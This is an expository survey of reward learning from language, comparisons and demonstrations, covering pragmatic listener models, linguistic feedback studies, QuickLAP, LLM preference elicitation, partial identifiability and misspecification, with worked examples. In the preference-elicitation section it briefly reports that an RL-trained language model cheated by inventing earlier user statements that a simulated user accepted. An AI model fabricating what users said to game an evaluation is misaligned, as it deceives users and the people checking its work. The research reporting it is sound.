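Behaviour shows what a person wants only in situations that have already come up, but people can also talk about things that are not present. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a mushroom forager, who can learn from a guide that some mushrooms are poisonous without having to find any. In the same way, Alice could have told her robot to stay out of lava, even though there was none in its training environment.

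But people leave a lot out. "Keep off the rug" doesn't specify whether a robot should go round the rug or stay where it is. The learner can infer some of what is missing by considering what else the speaker could have said.

### The procedure

The recipe of Jeon and colleagues applies to language in four steps:

1. List the utterances the speaker could have used.
2. Ground each utterance in the trajectories consistent with it, treating them all as equally likely.
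3. Under each candidate reward function, calculate each utterance's average reward over those trajectories.
4. Use the Boltzmann rule to find how likely the speaker was to choose the utterance they did, then apply Bayes' rule.

Suppose the owner in the rug example could have said any of three things. The table shows the average reward of each under the three candidates.

| Utterance | Stands for | Speed | Care | Quiet |
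|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep off the rug" | Detour or staying still | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Stay still" | Staying still | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Go straight" | Over the rug | 2 | −1 | −1 |

The owner says "Keep off the rug". Its average reward is 0.5 under every candidate, so its likelihood varies only because the rewards of the other utterances vary. An owner who wanted speed would probably have said "Go straight", which has a reward of 2 under Speed, so the likelihood of "Keep off the rug" is only e⁰·⁵ / (e⁰·⁵ + e⁰ + e²) ≈ 0.164. Under Quiet, "Stay still" would have been the better choice, and the likelihood is 0.348. Under Care, both alternatives are worse, and the likelihood is 0.547. With equal priors, the posterior is 0.516 for Care, 0.329 for Quiet and 0.155 for Speed.

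The robot should therefore take the detour, which has an average value of 0.67 over the posterior, compared with 0.33 for staying still and −0.53 for crossing the rug. Jeon and colleagues make the same point about the instruction "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves would obey it, but a person who wanted that would have told the robot not to move.

### Literal and pragmatic listeners

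Linguists use the word pragmatics for the study of how people understand more than the words literally state. The rational speech acts model, a standard account of this in cognitive science, has three parts:

- A literal listener, L₀, considers only the conventional meaning of the words. Here L₀ picks at random among the trajectories consistent with the utterance λ.
- A speaker, S₁, chooses words by predicting how the literal listener will respond: S₁(λ | r) ∝ exp(β · U(λ, r)), where U measures how well the utterance serves the speaker's purpose.
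- A pragmatic listener, L₁, reasons backwards from the words to the speaker's purpose: L₁(r | λ) ∝ S₁(λ | r) · P(r).

If U is the average reward of what the literal listener would do, the second line is the Boltzmann rule over utterances and the third is Bayes' rule. The four-step procedure is therefore a rational speech acts model.

In the usual version of the model, the speaker wants the listener to believe the truth, so U is the logarithm of the probability that L₀ gives to the true state of the world. Suppose the listener starts out thinking Alice is equally likely to have eaten all of the cookies or left a few. Alice says "I ate some of the cookies", which is literally true in both cases, but she could have said "all". With β = 1, she would say "all" two-thirds of the time if she had eaten them all, but could only say "some" if she had left a few. The listener therefore now believes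 there is a 75% chance that some cookies are left.

Many versions also subtract a cost for the effort of speaking. For example, the speaker in *PLEASQLARIFY* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) chooses an utterance with probability proportional to exp(β · U − cost). If "Keep off the rug" has a cost of 1 and the other two utterances have a cost of 0, the posterior for Care rises from 0.516 to 0.570, because an utterance that takes the owner more effort is stronger evidence.

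### Instructions, descriptions and evaluations

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) studied what people say after watching a learner act. They distinguished three forms of feedback, each of which refers to something different.

| Form | Example | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | "Good job" | Everything the learner just did |
| Instruction, in hindsight | "You should have gone to the living room" | The action the speaker mentions |
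| Description | "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" | The features the speaker mentions |

Their method turns each message into a list of features, f, and a number, ζ, for how positive it sounds. It assumes that ζ equals w · f plus Gaussian noise, where w holds the teacher's reward weights, and estimates w by linear regression. This is simpler than the four-step procedure because it needs no list of alternative utterances, but it treats the strength of the wording as a direct measure of reward.

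Praise also fits the Boltzmann rule. Jeon and colleagues model the person as choosing between praise, which stands for what the robot did, and criticism, which stands for what the person expected it to do. If the owner expected the robot to cross the rug but praises it for taking the detour, the likelihoods are the same as if the owner had compared the two routes and picked the detour.

To collect natural feedback, Sumers and colleagues paired up 208 people for a game. In each pair, a learner steered a robot to collect coloured shapes, and a teacher who could see what the shapes were worth sent chat messages after each of ten rounds. Evaluations appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions in 34% and instructions in 6%. Instructions were rare probably because the best route was hard to put into words. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and move to evaluations as the learner improved.

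The team then paired 148 new people with one of three programs in place of the human learner.

| Learner | Average share of the best possible score |
|---|---|
| Literal program | 34.7% |
| Neural network trained on the earlier games | 35.0% |
| Pragmatic program | 42.8% |
| Human | 44.3% |

The pragmatic program added two rules of thumb to the literal one. It counted a bare mention such as "pink circles" as praise, and it lowered the value of any feature the teacher left out. These rules closed most of the gap with human learners, even though the humans could also see their scores.

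The 2022 mushroom study asked when a helpful speaker should describe instead of instruct. An instruction names one mushroom to pick. A description gives the value of one feature, such as "blue is worth −2". Sumers and colleagues assumed that the speaker wants the listener to earn as much reward as possible over the next H choices, of which the speaker can see only the first:

U = (1/H) · (reward now) + (1 − 1/H) · (average reward later).

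For example, suppose an instruction earns a reward of 1 now and 0.2 in a typical later choice, while a description earns 0.8 now and 0.6 later. The instruction is better for the current choice alone, but over two choices the description averages 0.7 and the instruction only 0.6. Instructions therefore suit a closely supervised robot, and descriptions suit one that has to act alone.

Ninety-nine people played the guide and produced 2,772 utterances for tourists who would visit one, two or four mushroom patches. They mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to the others, as the model predicts. The researchers then measured how much reward different listeners would earn in new patches. A literal listener averaged 0.79. A pragmatic listener that was told how many patches the speaker had in mind averaged 0.93, and one that had to infer the number averaged 0.94.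 Pragmatic listeners that assumed a fixed number did worse, at 0.83 and 0.91. If people had followed the model exactly, the listener that was told the number should have done best, so its slightly lower score than the one that inferred it suggests that they didn't.

Many real requests mix the two forms. In Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, a customer says "I'd like the JetBlue flight", and that flight happens to be expensive. A learner that considers only the chosen flight might conclude that the customer likes expensive flights. The customer's words suggest that the airline mattered more. Lin and colleagues therefore combined two reasons for speaking:

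P(u | r) = α · P(u | the best option under r) + (1 − α) · P(u | r alone).

The first term covers words that pick out today's best flight, and the second covers words that describe the customer's general preferences. The team set α to 0.5.

The researchers paired crowd workers as customers and booking assistants and collected 2,568 utterances over 813 games. Each customer had a secret reward function with eight weights. The researchers inferred a reward from the customer's words and tested how often it picked the right flight from three new ones, where guessing would be right a third of the time. Accuracy was 52.8% using only the flight a request referred to, 57.8% using only the description, and 59.1% using both, which is roughly as good as knowing three of the eight weights exactly. The test used the 91 games in which the pairs had communicated best, so accuracy would probably be lower in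 ordinary conversations.

Words helped most at the start of a game, when customers mentioned their strongest preferences. Later they tended to repeat themselves, while each new choice of flight still provided information about all the features.

### Language models as interpreters

These studies relied on hand-written word lists or on small networks trained for a single task, so someone had to rebuild the grounding for each new setting. Researchers now use general language models, which can interpret almost any sentence, for several steps of the inference.

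Some researchers use a language model to list the possible meanings of a request. Chan and colleagues built a system that answers questions about a database. It uses a language model to generate many candidate queries that might answer the user's question, and groups those that would return similar results. If there are several groups, it asks the user about the difference it estimates to be most informative. In a study with twelve participants, the system helped people notice interpretations they hadn't anticipated. Ambiguous requests are common even between people. In a dataset of 2,459 conversations with database experts, 31.9% included a request that needed clarification.

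A language model can also supply the likelihood. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model to write answers conditioned on the feedback they would receive. By Bayes' rule, the probability of answer y to prompt x, given positive feedback c, is

π(y | x, c) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · P(c | x, y).

This has the same form as the optimal policy in reinforcement learning from human feedback, with λ = 1 and a reward of ln P(c | x, y). So if users would praise one answer 60% of the time and another 20% of the time, the difference in reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. A developer can collect comments from human users but can't calculate the exact probability of each comment. The developer can calculate this probability for a language model that stands in for the users, but it then describes the model's reactions.

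*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) studies a learner that receives comments but never sees a reward. It measures the learner's performance by total regret over time. The guarantees assume that the learner can interpret the comments, so they don't cover a learner that misunderstands them.

### QuickLAP: combining a comment with a nudge

A person can correct a robot by hand and explain the correction at the same time. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who turns the wheel of a semi-autonomous car near some roadworks and says "Stay away from the cones!" The turn is ambiguous because it moves the car away from a cone but may also take it out of the centre of its lane or closer to a puddle. The words identify the cone but don't indicate how much it matters.

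The car's reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed, position in the lane and distance from cones. After each correction, QuickLAP updates the weights in four steps:

1. Measure the nudge. For each feature, subtract its value on the car's planned path from its value on the corrected path. Call the difference ΔΦ.
2. Pick the relevant features. A language model reads the comment and the differences and marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant.
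3. Propose a shift. A second call to a language model suggests a change μ in each weight and gives a confidence m between 0 and 1.
4. Merge the evidence. The system calculates the most probable change in each weight.

For the last step, let δ be the change in one weight. Up to a constant, the logarithm of its posterior probability is

δ · ΔΦ − Λδ²/2 − (μ − δ)²/(2σ²).

The first term comes from a simplified Boltzmann model of the nudge, in which people push towards trajectories with more reward. The second is a Gaussian prior that keeps the weight near its old value. Λ is about 1 for relevant features and about a million for the others, which holds those almost fixed. The third treats the language model's proposal as a noisy measurement of the change the person wants. Its variance, σ², is roughly k²(1 − m)²/m², where k is a constant, so it shrinks as confidence grows. Setting the derivative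 to zero gives

δ = (σ² · ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1).

Suppose the nudge raised the distance feature for a cone by 0.3 and the language model proposes raising its weight by 4. With Λ = 1 and k = 1, the result depends on the confidence like this:

| Confidence m | σ² | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Very large | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 3.78 |

At zero confidence, the system learns only from the nudge. At high confidence it mostly accepts the proposal.

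Abi Nader and colleagues first tested this with simulated people, whose comments ranged from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone". They measured error as the squared distance between the learned and true weights, after rescaling both. On a road with a cone and a puddle, learning from nudges alone gave an error of 0.59. Using the comments only to pick the relevant features reduced it to 0.30, and the full method reduced it to 0.08. Most of the improvement therefore came from the comments, which did more than identify the relevant features.

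The simulated nudge added little to the final update. A version that used only the language model's proposal had an error of 0.043 on a robot arm task, compared with 0.044 for the full method. On the most complex road, the errors were 0.202 and 0.206. But the language models in this version were still given ΔΦ, the change the nudge had made to each feature. The full method may therefore count some of the same evidence twice, once through ΔΦ and again through a proposal based partly on ΔΦ.

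In a pilot, twelve expert users corrected a robot arm, and the full method did about as well as language alone. Nudges mattered more in a later study with ordinary users. Fifteen people saw how a simulated car should drive, then taught it with a steering wheel and their voice. The full method learned more accurate weights than either nudges alone (p = 0.040) or language alone (p = 0.015), and participants ranked it above both. They found it significantly more understandable and collaborative than nudges alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

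Abi Nader and colleagues attribute the difference to how non-experts talk. Participants said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any single feature. One told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it, and the system avoided the wrong update that the steering alone would have caused. When another said "coin" instead of "cone", the language model interpreted the word correctly because there was a cone on the road.

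The method needs a list of features in advance. It also assumes that the proposed shifts are right on average and that the confidence scores are meaningful, which the team did not test directly. Recording, transcribing and interpreting a comment took roughly three to six seconds in total, so the car would often have passed the cone before the update arrived.

### Asking people what they want

A system can also ask people about their preferences instead of relying on what they volunteer, and much of the work from 2025 and 2026 uses language models to do this in open-ended conversation. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) start with a complete user profile, remove the answers one by one, and train a model to ask questions that recover them. The system in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences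 for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) asks questions such as whether the user prefers healthy snacks or treats. It decides when to stop asking, then writes a short list of rules to follow in later tasks. Like a rubric, these rules record only one interpretation of what the person wants and leave out others that would fit the same answers.

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, keep a posterior over the user's preferences instead. Their system first learns from complete profiles which preferences tend to go together, such as wanting detailed explanations and wanting worked examples. It then updates the posterior for a new user after each answer, including for topics it hasn't asked about. After at most five questions, its responses matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a language model trained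 by reinforcement learning to ask questions. The language model had 8 billion parameters, while the model of user preferences had about 12,000.

The users were simulated and answered as briefly as possible. When Bose and colleagues made them more talkative, the language model trained by reinforcement learning cheated by inventing things the user had supposedly said earlier, which the simulated user accepted. Asking can also do harm without cheating. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation in which 29% of attempts to find out a user's preferences led to answers that suited the user less than a generic one.

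More fundamentally, people may not have a preference until they know more about the options. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread. Asking this person which depth they want is pointless. The paper divides features into those a person can judge straight away, those they can judge after seeing examples, and those they can judge only after an explanation.

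They asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. One person could need an explanation of a feature that another person did not.

The team then built a shopping test with simulated customers who learn in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the customer's complete preferences at the start, but customers ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time after a conversation with it. None of the five models, all older than today's best, exceeded 56% on any type of product. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but hardly ever explained a technical feature unless asked. Replacing one model's descriptions of its examples with complete descriptions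 raised its average success rate from 36% to 46%.

*When and How to Ask* (2026) surveyed 328 people about which questions they would want from a recommendation system. Early in a conversation they mostly preferred questions about general attributes over questions about specific items, but no single approach suited every stage.

These results raise a problem for the likelihood used in reward learning, which usually assumes that the person's reward function existed before the conversation and that each answer gives partial evidence about it. If an explanation helps form the preference, two fair explanations might lead the same person to different answers, and the learner would treat either answer as evidence of what the person had wanted all along.

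### Speakers who don't fit the model

The inference from "Keep off the rug" depended on a list of alternatives that someone had to invent. Suppose the list also includes "Take the detour". An owner whose true reward is Care now has a better way to ask for what they want, so not using it counts against Care. The posterior becomes 0.408 for Care, 0.408 for Quiet and 0.184 for Speed, and the robot can no longer use the same words to tell Care from Quiet. It would still take the detour in this room, but it would be less sure whether the owner wants it to cross other rooms.

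Nobody can list everything a person might have said. Lin and colleagues used short utterances from their training data as alternatives. A language model can generate alternatives that fit the situation better, but they are still guesses about what this speaker considered. Chan and colleagues' system has a similar limit, because it can only offer meanings its language model generated. If the list leaves out what the user meant, narrowing it down can't recover that meaning.

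Vagueness is easier to handle when the system can detect it. QuickLAP gives a comment like "Be careful" less weight if the language model reports low confidence. But a speaker may not realise they are being vague. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a user asks "What products do we sell?" and expects a list of product names, while the system tends to show every column of the sales table. The user has no reason to be more specific, because they don't know which other readings the system rates as likely.

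Insincere speech is harder to handle. A simple precaution is to assume the owner sometimes picks an utterance at random. If the owner does this 20% of the time, the posterior for Care in the original example falls from 0.516 to 0.481. This protects against slips of the tongue, but not against politeness, exaggeration or deliberate lies, because they push the evidence in a consistent direction.

The speaker model can predict exaggeration where there is none. In the mushroom study, a speaker who cares only about the listener's reward would sometimes say that spots are worth +2 when they are worth +1, because the larger number makes the listener more likely to pick the right mushroom. Participants regularly chose the true statement instead. A learner using this model would therefore draw weaker conclusions from people's descriptions than it should. Sumers and colleagues suggest combining their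 model with one in which speakers also want to be informative.

People may also speak differently to a machine, depending on how much they expect it to work out. There is more evidence about how they listen to one. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) asked 114 people to monitor four drones with the help of a voice assistant. When the assistant left out details they were expected to know already, people understood its alerts almost as reliably as full ones. But the paper also cites an experiment in which people read less into an ambiguous message when they believed it came from ChatGPT rather than a person. If people are similarly doubtful about what a machine can infer from their own words, they may spell everything out or use fixed commands. If an owner thinks the robot understands only "keep off" and "stop", the fact that they didn't say "Take the detour" doesn't show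 that they rejected it.

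## What each kind of evidence leaves undetermined

Even with unlimited data and a perfect model of how the person chooses, a learner may fail to find the person's reward function, because several reward functions can fit the data equally well. Researchers call this partial identifiability. In the earlier example of the person who moved between the study and the kitchen, three different sets of rewards explained the same behaviour exactly. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, so it helps to know in advance whether the missing information matters.

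Skalse and colleagues propose a test of whether a data source is good enough for an intended use. They first group reward functions that would produce exactly the same data. Unlimited data can identify the right group, but not the right member of it. They then check whether members of the same group would give different results in the intended use. The source is good enough if f(r) = f(r′) always implies g(r) = g(r′), where f(r) is the data that reward function r produces and g(r) is the result someone wants to compute from r, such as the best policy.

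For instance, adding 5 to the reward of every route in the rug example changes no comparison between routes. The added 5 doesn't affect which route a robot should pick, but it can affect whether the robot should do this errand or some other task.

The groups also partially order the sources by how informative they are. Source A is at least as informative as source B if A separates every pair of reward functions that B separates. Two sources are incomparable if each separates some pair that the other doesn't.

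### Two changes that data can miss

Potential shaping moves reward earlier or later. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. These additions cancel along a trajectory except at its two ends, so the return of a complete trajectory changes by −Φ(start), whatever the person does afterwards.

Suppose a robot with a discount factor of 0.5 can go from its dock straight to a desk for a reward of 3, or go by way of a shelf, earning 1 on the first step and 6 on the second, for a return of 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4. If the shelf has a potential of 10 and the other places have 0, potential shaping changes the reward for the first step to 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 and for the second to 6 − 10 = −4. The return is still 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4. The three sets of rewards for the study and the kitchen also differ only by potential shaping.

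Redistribution over successor states moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action. It applies when the reward for a step depends on the state it leads to, and that state is partly random. For example, half of all attempts to cross a wet floor might end in a fall, with the journey ending either way.

| Reward function | Stays upright | Falls | Average on the wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|
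| Dislikes falling | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Likes falling | −6 | 10 | 2 |

A person who chooses by expected return would cross equally often under either reward function, so even a complete record of their policy on this floor can't show whether they like falling.

### What each source leaves open

Skalse and colleagues worked out the groups for the most common sources. A fragment is any part of a trajectory, and "noisy" means the person follows the Boltzmann rule. Every source also leaves undetermined the rewards for steps that can't happen, and sources based on full trajectories don't determine the rewards for steps that can't be reached from the start.

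| Evidence | What else it leaves open | Enough to find a best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| Boltzmann policy | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Nothing | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Potential shaping, if all starting states have the same potential | Yes |
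| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | The scale, and in some environments any change that keeps the rewards in order and zero at zero | Not always |
| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | The scale, the same shaping as in the noisy case, and sometimes more | Not always |

The first row assumes that the person takes each optimal action at least some of the time. The noisy rows assume that the learner knows β. If it doesn't, the scale of the rewards is also undetermined, though the scale doesn't affect which policy is best.

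An optimal policy is enough to find a best policy, but it reveals little about how the true reward ranks the others. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a Boltzmann policy determines how the true reward ranks every policy in the environment, while an optimal policy does so only in trivial environments or special cases. The full ranking matters because training often stops short of the best policy, and the developer then needs a reward that distinguishes a decent policy from a terrible one.

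The theorem behind the row for noisy fragments assumes that people can compare fragments of any length, including one step against no steps. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, but an empty fragment has zero reward, so if the person prefers the step with probability p, its reward is ln[p/(1 − p)]/β. Real systems don't usually include such comparisons. When all the clips have the same length, adding the same number to every step's reward changes no answer. Similarly, the row for full trajectories assumes that people compare trajectories with different starting points, which labellers who only compare answers to the same prompt never do.

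### Why mistakes are informative

A person who makes Boltzmann mistakes reveals more than one who makes no mistakes, because the frequency of the mistakes shows how large a difference in reward is, as it did with the person who sometimes left the study.

Suppose one owner in the rug example has the reward Care, which gives 1 for the detour, 0 for staying still and −1 for crossing the rug. A second owner has the same reward, except that crossing the rug gives −100. Without noise, both owners give the same answer to every comparison of the three routes. With noise and β = 1, the first owner prefers crossing the rug to staying still in 27% of answers, and the second practically never does.

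The difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the robot can attempt a detour on which it slips onto the rug 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 for the first owner and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−100) = −9.1 for the second, so the first owner would want the robot to try the detour and the second would want it to stay still.

In some environments, noiseless comparisons of fragments can also reveal the sizes, for example when a person is exactly indifferent between one step of one kind and two steps of another. Asking about gambles works more generally. Skalse and colleagues show that noiseless preferences between gambles over full trajectories leave undetermined only the reward's scale, potential shaping in which all starting states have the same potential, and the rewards of unreachable steps.

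Noisy comparisons can show how strong a preference is, but this depends heavily on the form of the noise. Suppose a person picks the worse option 10% of the time, however much worse it is. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 would infer a reward difference of ln 9, or about 2.2, from any pair. That number comes entirely from the assumption, because the person's error rate doesn't depend on the size of the difference. The learner couldn't detect the mistake from one pair, but with three options it would find a contradiction, because the two smaller gaps should add up to 4.4 and it would infer 2.2 between the best and worst options too.

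### Using a reward somewhere new

So far, the reward has been applied only in the environment where the learner inferred it. Suppose the floor dries, so that only 10% of crossings end in a fall. The average reward for crossing is now 8.4 for someone who dislikes falling and −4.4 for someone who likes it. The two reward functions matched perfectly on the wet floor, but now crossing is better under the first and staying put is better under the second.

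Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen to almost any extent. Take every action whose outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, and choose any number at all for its expected reward there. Some reward function produces exactly those numbers while matching the true reward's averages in the old environment. For the floor, let x be the reward for staying upright and y the reward for falling:

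0.5x + 0.5y = 2 and 0.9x + 0.1y = L.

These equations have a solution for every L. If L is 100, then x is 124.5 and y is −120.5. The result applies to any source that leaves redistribution undetermined, including optimal and Boltzmann policies. It doesn't apply to noisy comparisons of trajectories, because the person comparing them sees a fall and can object to it.

Skalse and Abate strengthen the result using a distance between reward functions that tracks the worst loss from optimising one instead of the other. However slightly the new environment differs, each group contains reward functions that are as far apart there as the measure allows. The same holds when only the discount factor changes and the source leaves potential shaping undetermined. In the example with the shelf, raising the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the longer route worth 6.4 under the original rewards but only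 2.4 under the shaped ones. The direct route is worth 3 under both, so the longer route is now best under the original rewards and the direct route is best under the shaped ones.

These theorems allow rewards of any size, so their conclusions are more pessimistic than many applications require. Suppose we know that all rewards lie between −10 and 10, and that staying put earns 0. If the new floor causes falls 49% of the time instead of 50%, the average reward for crossing must lie between 1.84 and 2.16, so crossing is still the right choice. If the new floor causes falls 10% of the time, the average could be anything from −4.4 to 8.4. The test based on groups finds missing information in both cases, but that information could change the decision only in the second case.

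Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, criticise the test for this reason and propose measuring the possible loss instead. They find each decision's largest loss under any reward function that fits the data, then choose the decision for which this loss is smallest. On the floor with 10% falls, the largest loss is 4.4 for crossing and 8.4 for staying put, so of these two plans the robot should cross. The remaining 4.4 measures how uninformative the data are for this decision. If that is too much to risk, the developer needs more evidence.

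Redistribution also requires that the reward can depend on the successor state. If the reward can depend only on the current state and action, the transfer theorem no longer applies. But that restriction is an assumption about the person, and someone who minds falling cares how the step ends. A modeller can make "fallen" a state with its own reward, but this works only if the data include falls. Potential shaping also remains possible under this restriction in most environments.

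Much of the more hopeful work on transfer makes this assumption, including the proof by Cao and colleagues that observing a person in two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify their reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that environments can meet the formal condition for this and still be too similar to be useful. In their example, a person prefers one of two states, but the person's actions have no effect on the next state in one environment and almost none in the other. The opposite of the true reward explains both policies almost perfectly, but does badly in a third environment where actions matter. They replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different the environments are, and also prove that a reward learned in one environment can still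 work after small changes to its dynamics. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environment for each demonstration. Their method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

### Stated rewards and utterances

The theorems don't cover stated rewards or utterances, but the same test applies. In Jeon and colleagues' method, both kinds of evidence depend on the true reward only through the trajectories they stand for. If two reward functions give those trajectories the same returns, up to a constant, no amount of this evidence can distinguish them.

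When the owner writes a reward for the room without a rug, the only relevant trajectories are going straight across and staying still. Even a thousand designers with the same true reward would reveal only the difference in reward between those two trajectories, and that difference is the same for Speed and Care. In the room with the rug, the three possible rewards lead to three different routes, so enough designers would reveal everything about the true reward except the constant.

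For utterances, suppose the owner can say only "Keep off the rug" or "Go straight". The first covers both the detour and staying still, and each sentence has the same average reward under Care as under Quiet. The owner would therefore say each sentence equally often under either reward, and the robot could never learn from them whether to take the detour or stay still. This is much like redistribution, except that the reward moves between the possible meanings of a sentence instead of the possible outcomes of an action. Adding the sentence "Stay still" solves the problem, because the owner can then refer to one of the two meanings separately.

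A learner can use an utterance to learn about things absent from its present surroundings, but only if its grounding also maps the utterance to trips through other surroundings. If it maps "Stay out of the lava" only to trips through its present surroundings, and they contain no lava, every trip satisfies the instruction and the learner finds out nothing about lava.

### Do comparisons beat demonstrations?

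*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* compares sources of feedback for a teacher who knows the true reward and wants to convey it. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the teacher makes no mistakes, so each piece of feedback rules out some of the possible weights. The paper states in three propositions that unlimited comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of weights than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops.

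A demonstration shows that one trajectory is at least as good as every other from the same start. A correction shows that one trajectory is better than another from the same start, and an emergency stop shows that halting is better than continuing. These are all comparisons, so a teacher who can compare any two trajectories can convey everything that demonstrations, corrections and emergency stops can. Comparisons can also rank two bad trajectories, which demonstrations of the best behaviour never do.

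This proves that comparisons are at least as informative. The claim that they are strictly more informative depends on an assumption in the appendix that at least one comparison doesn't already follow from the other feedback. This is usually plausible, but it is close to the conclusion itself. The propositions also allow comparisons between trajectories with different starting points. If people could compare only trajectories with the same starting point, as when labellers compare answers to one prompt, unlimited comparisons would rule out exactly the same weights as unlimited corrections.

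The paper's treatment of demonstrations is a more serious limitation. When outcomes are random, a demonstrated trajectory needn't be better than the alternatives, because a lucky trip under a bad plan can turn out better than an unlucky trip under the best one. The paper's experiments avoid this problem by using environments without randomness. With randomness, demonstrations can even be more informative than comparisons. Noiseless comparisons of the three routes couldn't show whether the owner would want the risky detour, but watching an optimal owner accept or refuse it would. The propositions are therefore most useful for predictable environments, and they don't contradict the finding of Skalse and colleagues that noiseless comparisons can provide too little information for planning.

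They also hold only for unlimited feedback. In a small grid world with five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible weights, because each demonstration ranks above many alternatives at once, while each comparison adds one inequality. Comparisons roughly caught up after 15 to 20 comparisons.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* also proves that if trajectories in a second environment can differ in ways that no two trajectories in the first do, even unlimited feedback of every kind in the first leaves open some weights that the second could rule out. For example, no two trips in the room without a rug differ in how much they use the rug.

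### Joining sources

When no single source is enough to determine the reward, two together may be. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two incomparable sources always leaves less undetermined than either source alone. Two sources are incomparable when some change to the reward alters the first source's data but not the second's, and some other change does the reverse. Each source therefore rules out rewards that the other allows.

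One example uses two idealised sources of evidence. The expected return of each action in each state rules out potential shaping but not redistribution. The exact return of each full trajectory rules out redistribution but only some potential shaping. Together, the two sources can distinguish reward functions that one source alone could not.

However, Skalse and colleagues caution that, within one environment, most sources appear to leave similar things undetermined. For many pairs of sources, unlimited data from the more informative one would make the other redundant. For example, noisy comparisons of full trajectories already determine everything that observing a Boltzmann policy from the same starting states would. Skalse and colleagues suggest that data from several environments may help more. We couldn't tell from the person's policy on the wet floor whether they liked falling, but if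 they cross more often once the floor is dry, we can infer that they would rather stay upright.

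## When the model of the person is wrong

A learner may assume the wrong noise level or the wrong list of options, treat systematic mistakes as random, or wrongly assume that the evaluator sees everything. Researchers call any such mismatch between the model and the person misspecification. Some mismatches only slow learning, while others lead the learner to infer the opposite of what the person wants.

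### The noise level

Many systems set β to 1, or to some other fixed value, for every kind of feedback. But steering a robot by hand is harder than picking the better of two recordings, so the same person will probably make more mistakes at it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated β separately for each kind of feedback. They told the person which reward function r to pursue, collected some feedback, and chose the β that made this feedback most probable:

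β̂ = the β that maximises Σ [β · r(ψ(c)) − ln Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))].

The outer sum runs over the person's choices c, and the inner sum runs over the options c′ available for each choice. At the best β, the average reward the model predicts equals the average reward of the person's actual choices. So if the owner in the rug example is told to pursue Care and falls short of the best route by 0.42 on average, the estimate is β = 1, as in the earlier table of shortfalls.

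The team tested this on simulated people in a grid of coloured squares. They estimated β from five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards, then used five more pieces to infer an unknown reward. The estimated β worked about as well as the true one. A fixed β of 1 did much worse when the simulated person was noisier than that value implies, but almost as well when the person was more reliable.

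The rug example shows why overestimating β is the worse mistake. Suppose the true reward is Care, which has a prior probability of one third. The table shows Care's posterior probability after the owner chooses once among the three routes.

| Assumed β | Owner picks the detour | Owner slips and picks the rug |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.002 |

If the learner assumes a high β, a single mistake by the person leads it to almost rule out their true preferences. A low β avoids this, but the learner then draws only weak conclusions from good choices as well as bad ones.

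A person who never errs can still give an answer that is more probable under the wrong reward. An owner with the reward Quiet, for example, will prefer the detour to crossing the rug, but this answer is more probable under Care at every positive β, because Care puts a larger gap between the two routes. Ghosal and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a low β is harmless if the person never errs, on the grounds that the true reward then has the highest likelihood whatever β the learner assumes. Their advice to assume too low a β rather than too high a one still holds, for the reason in the table.

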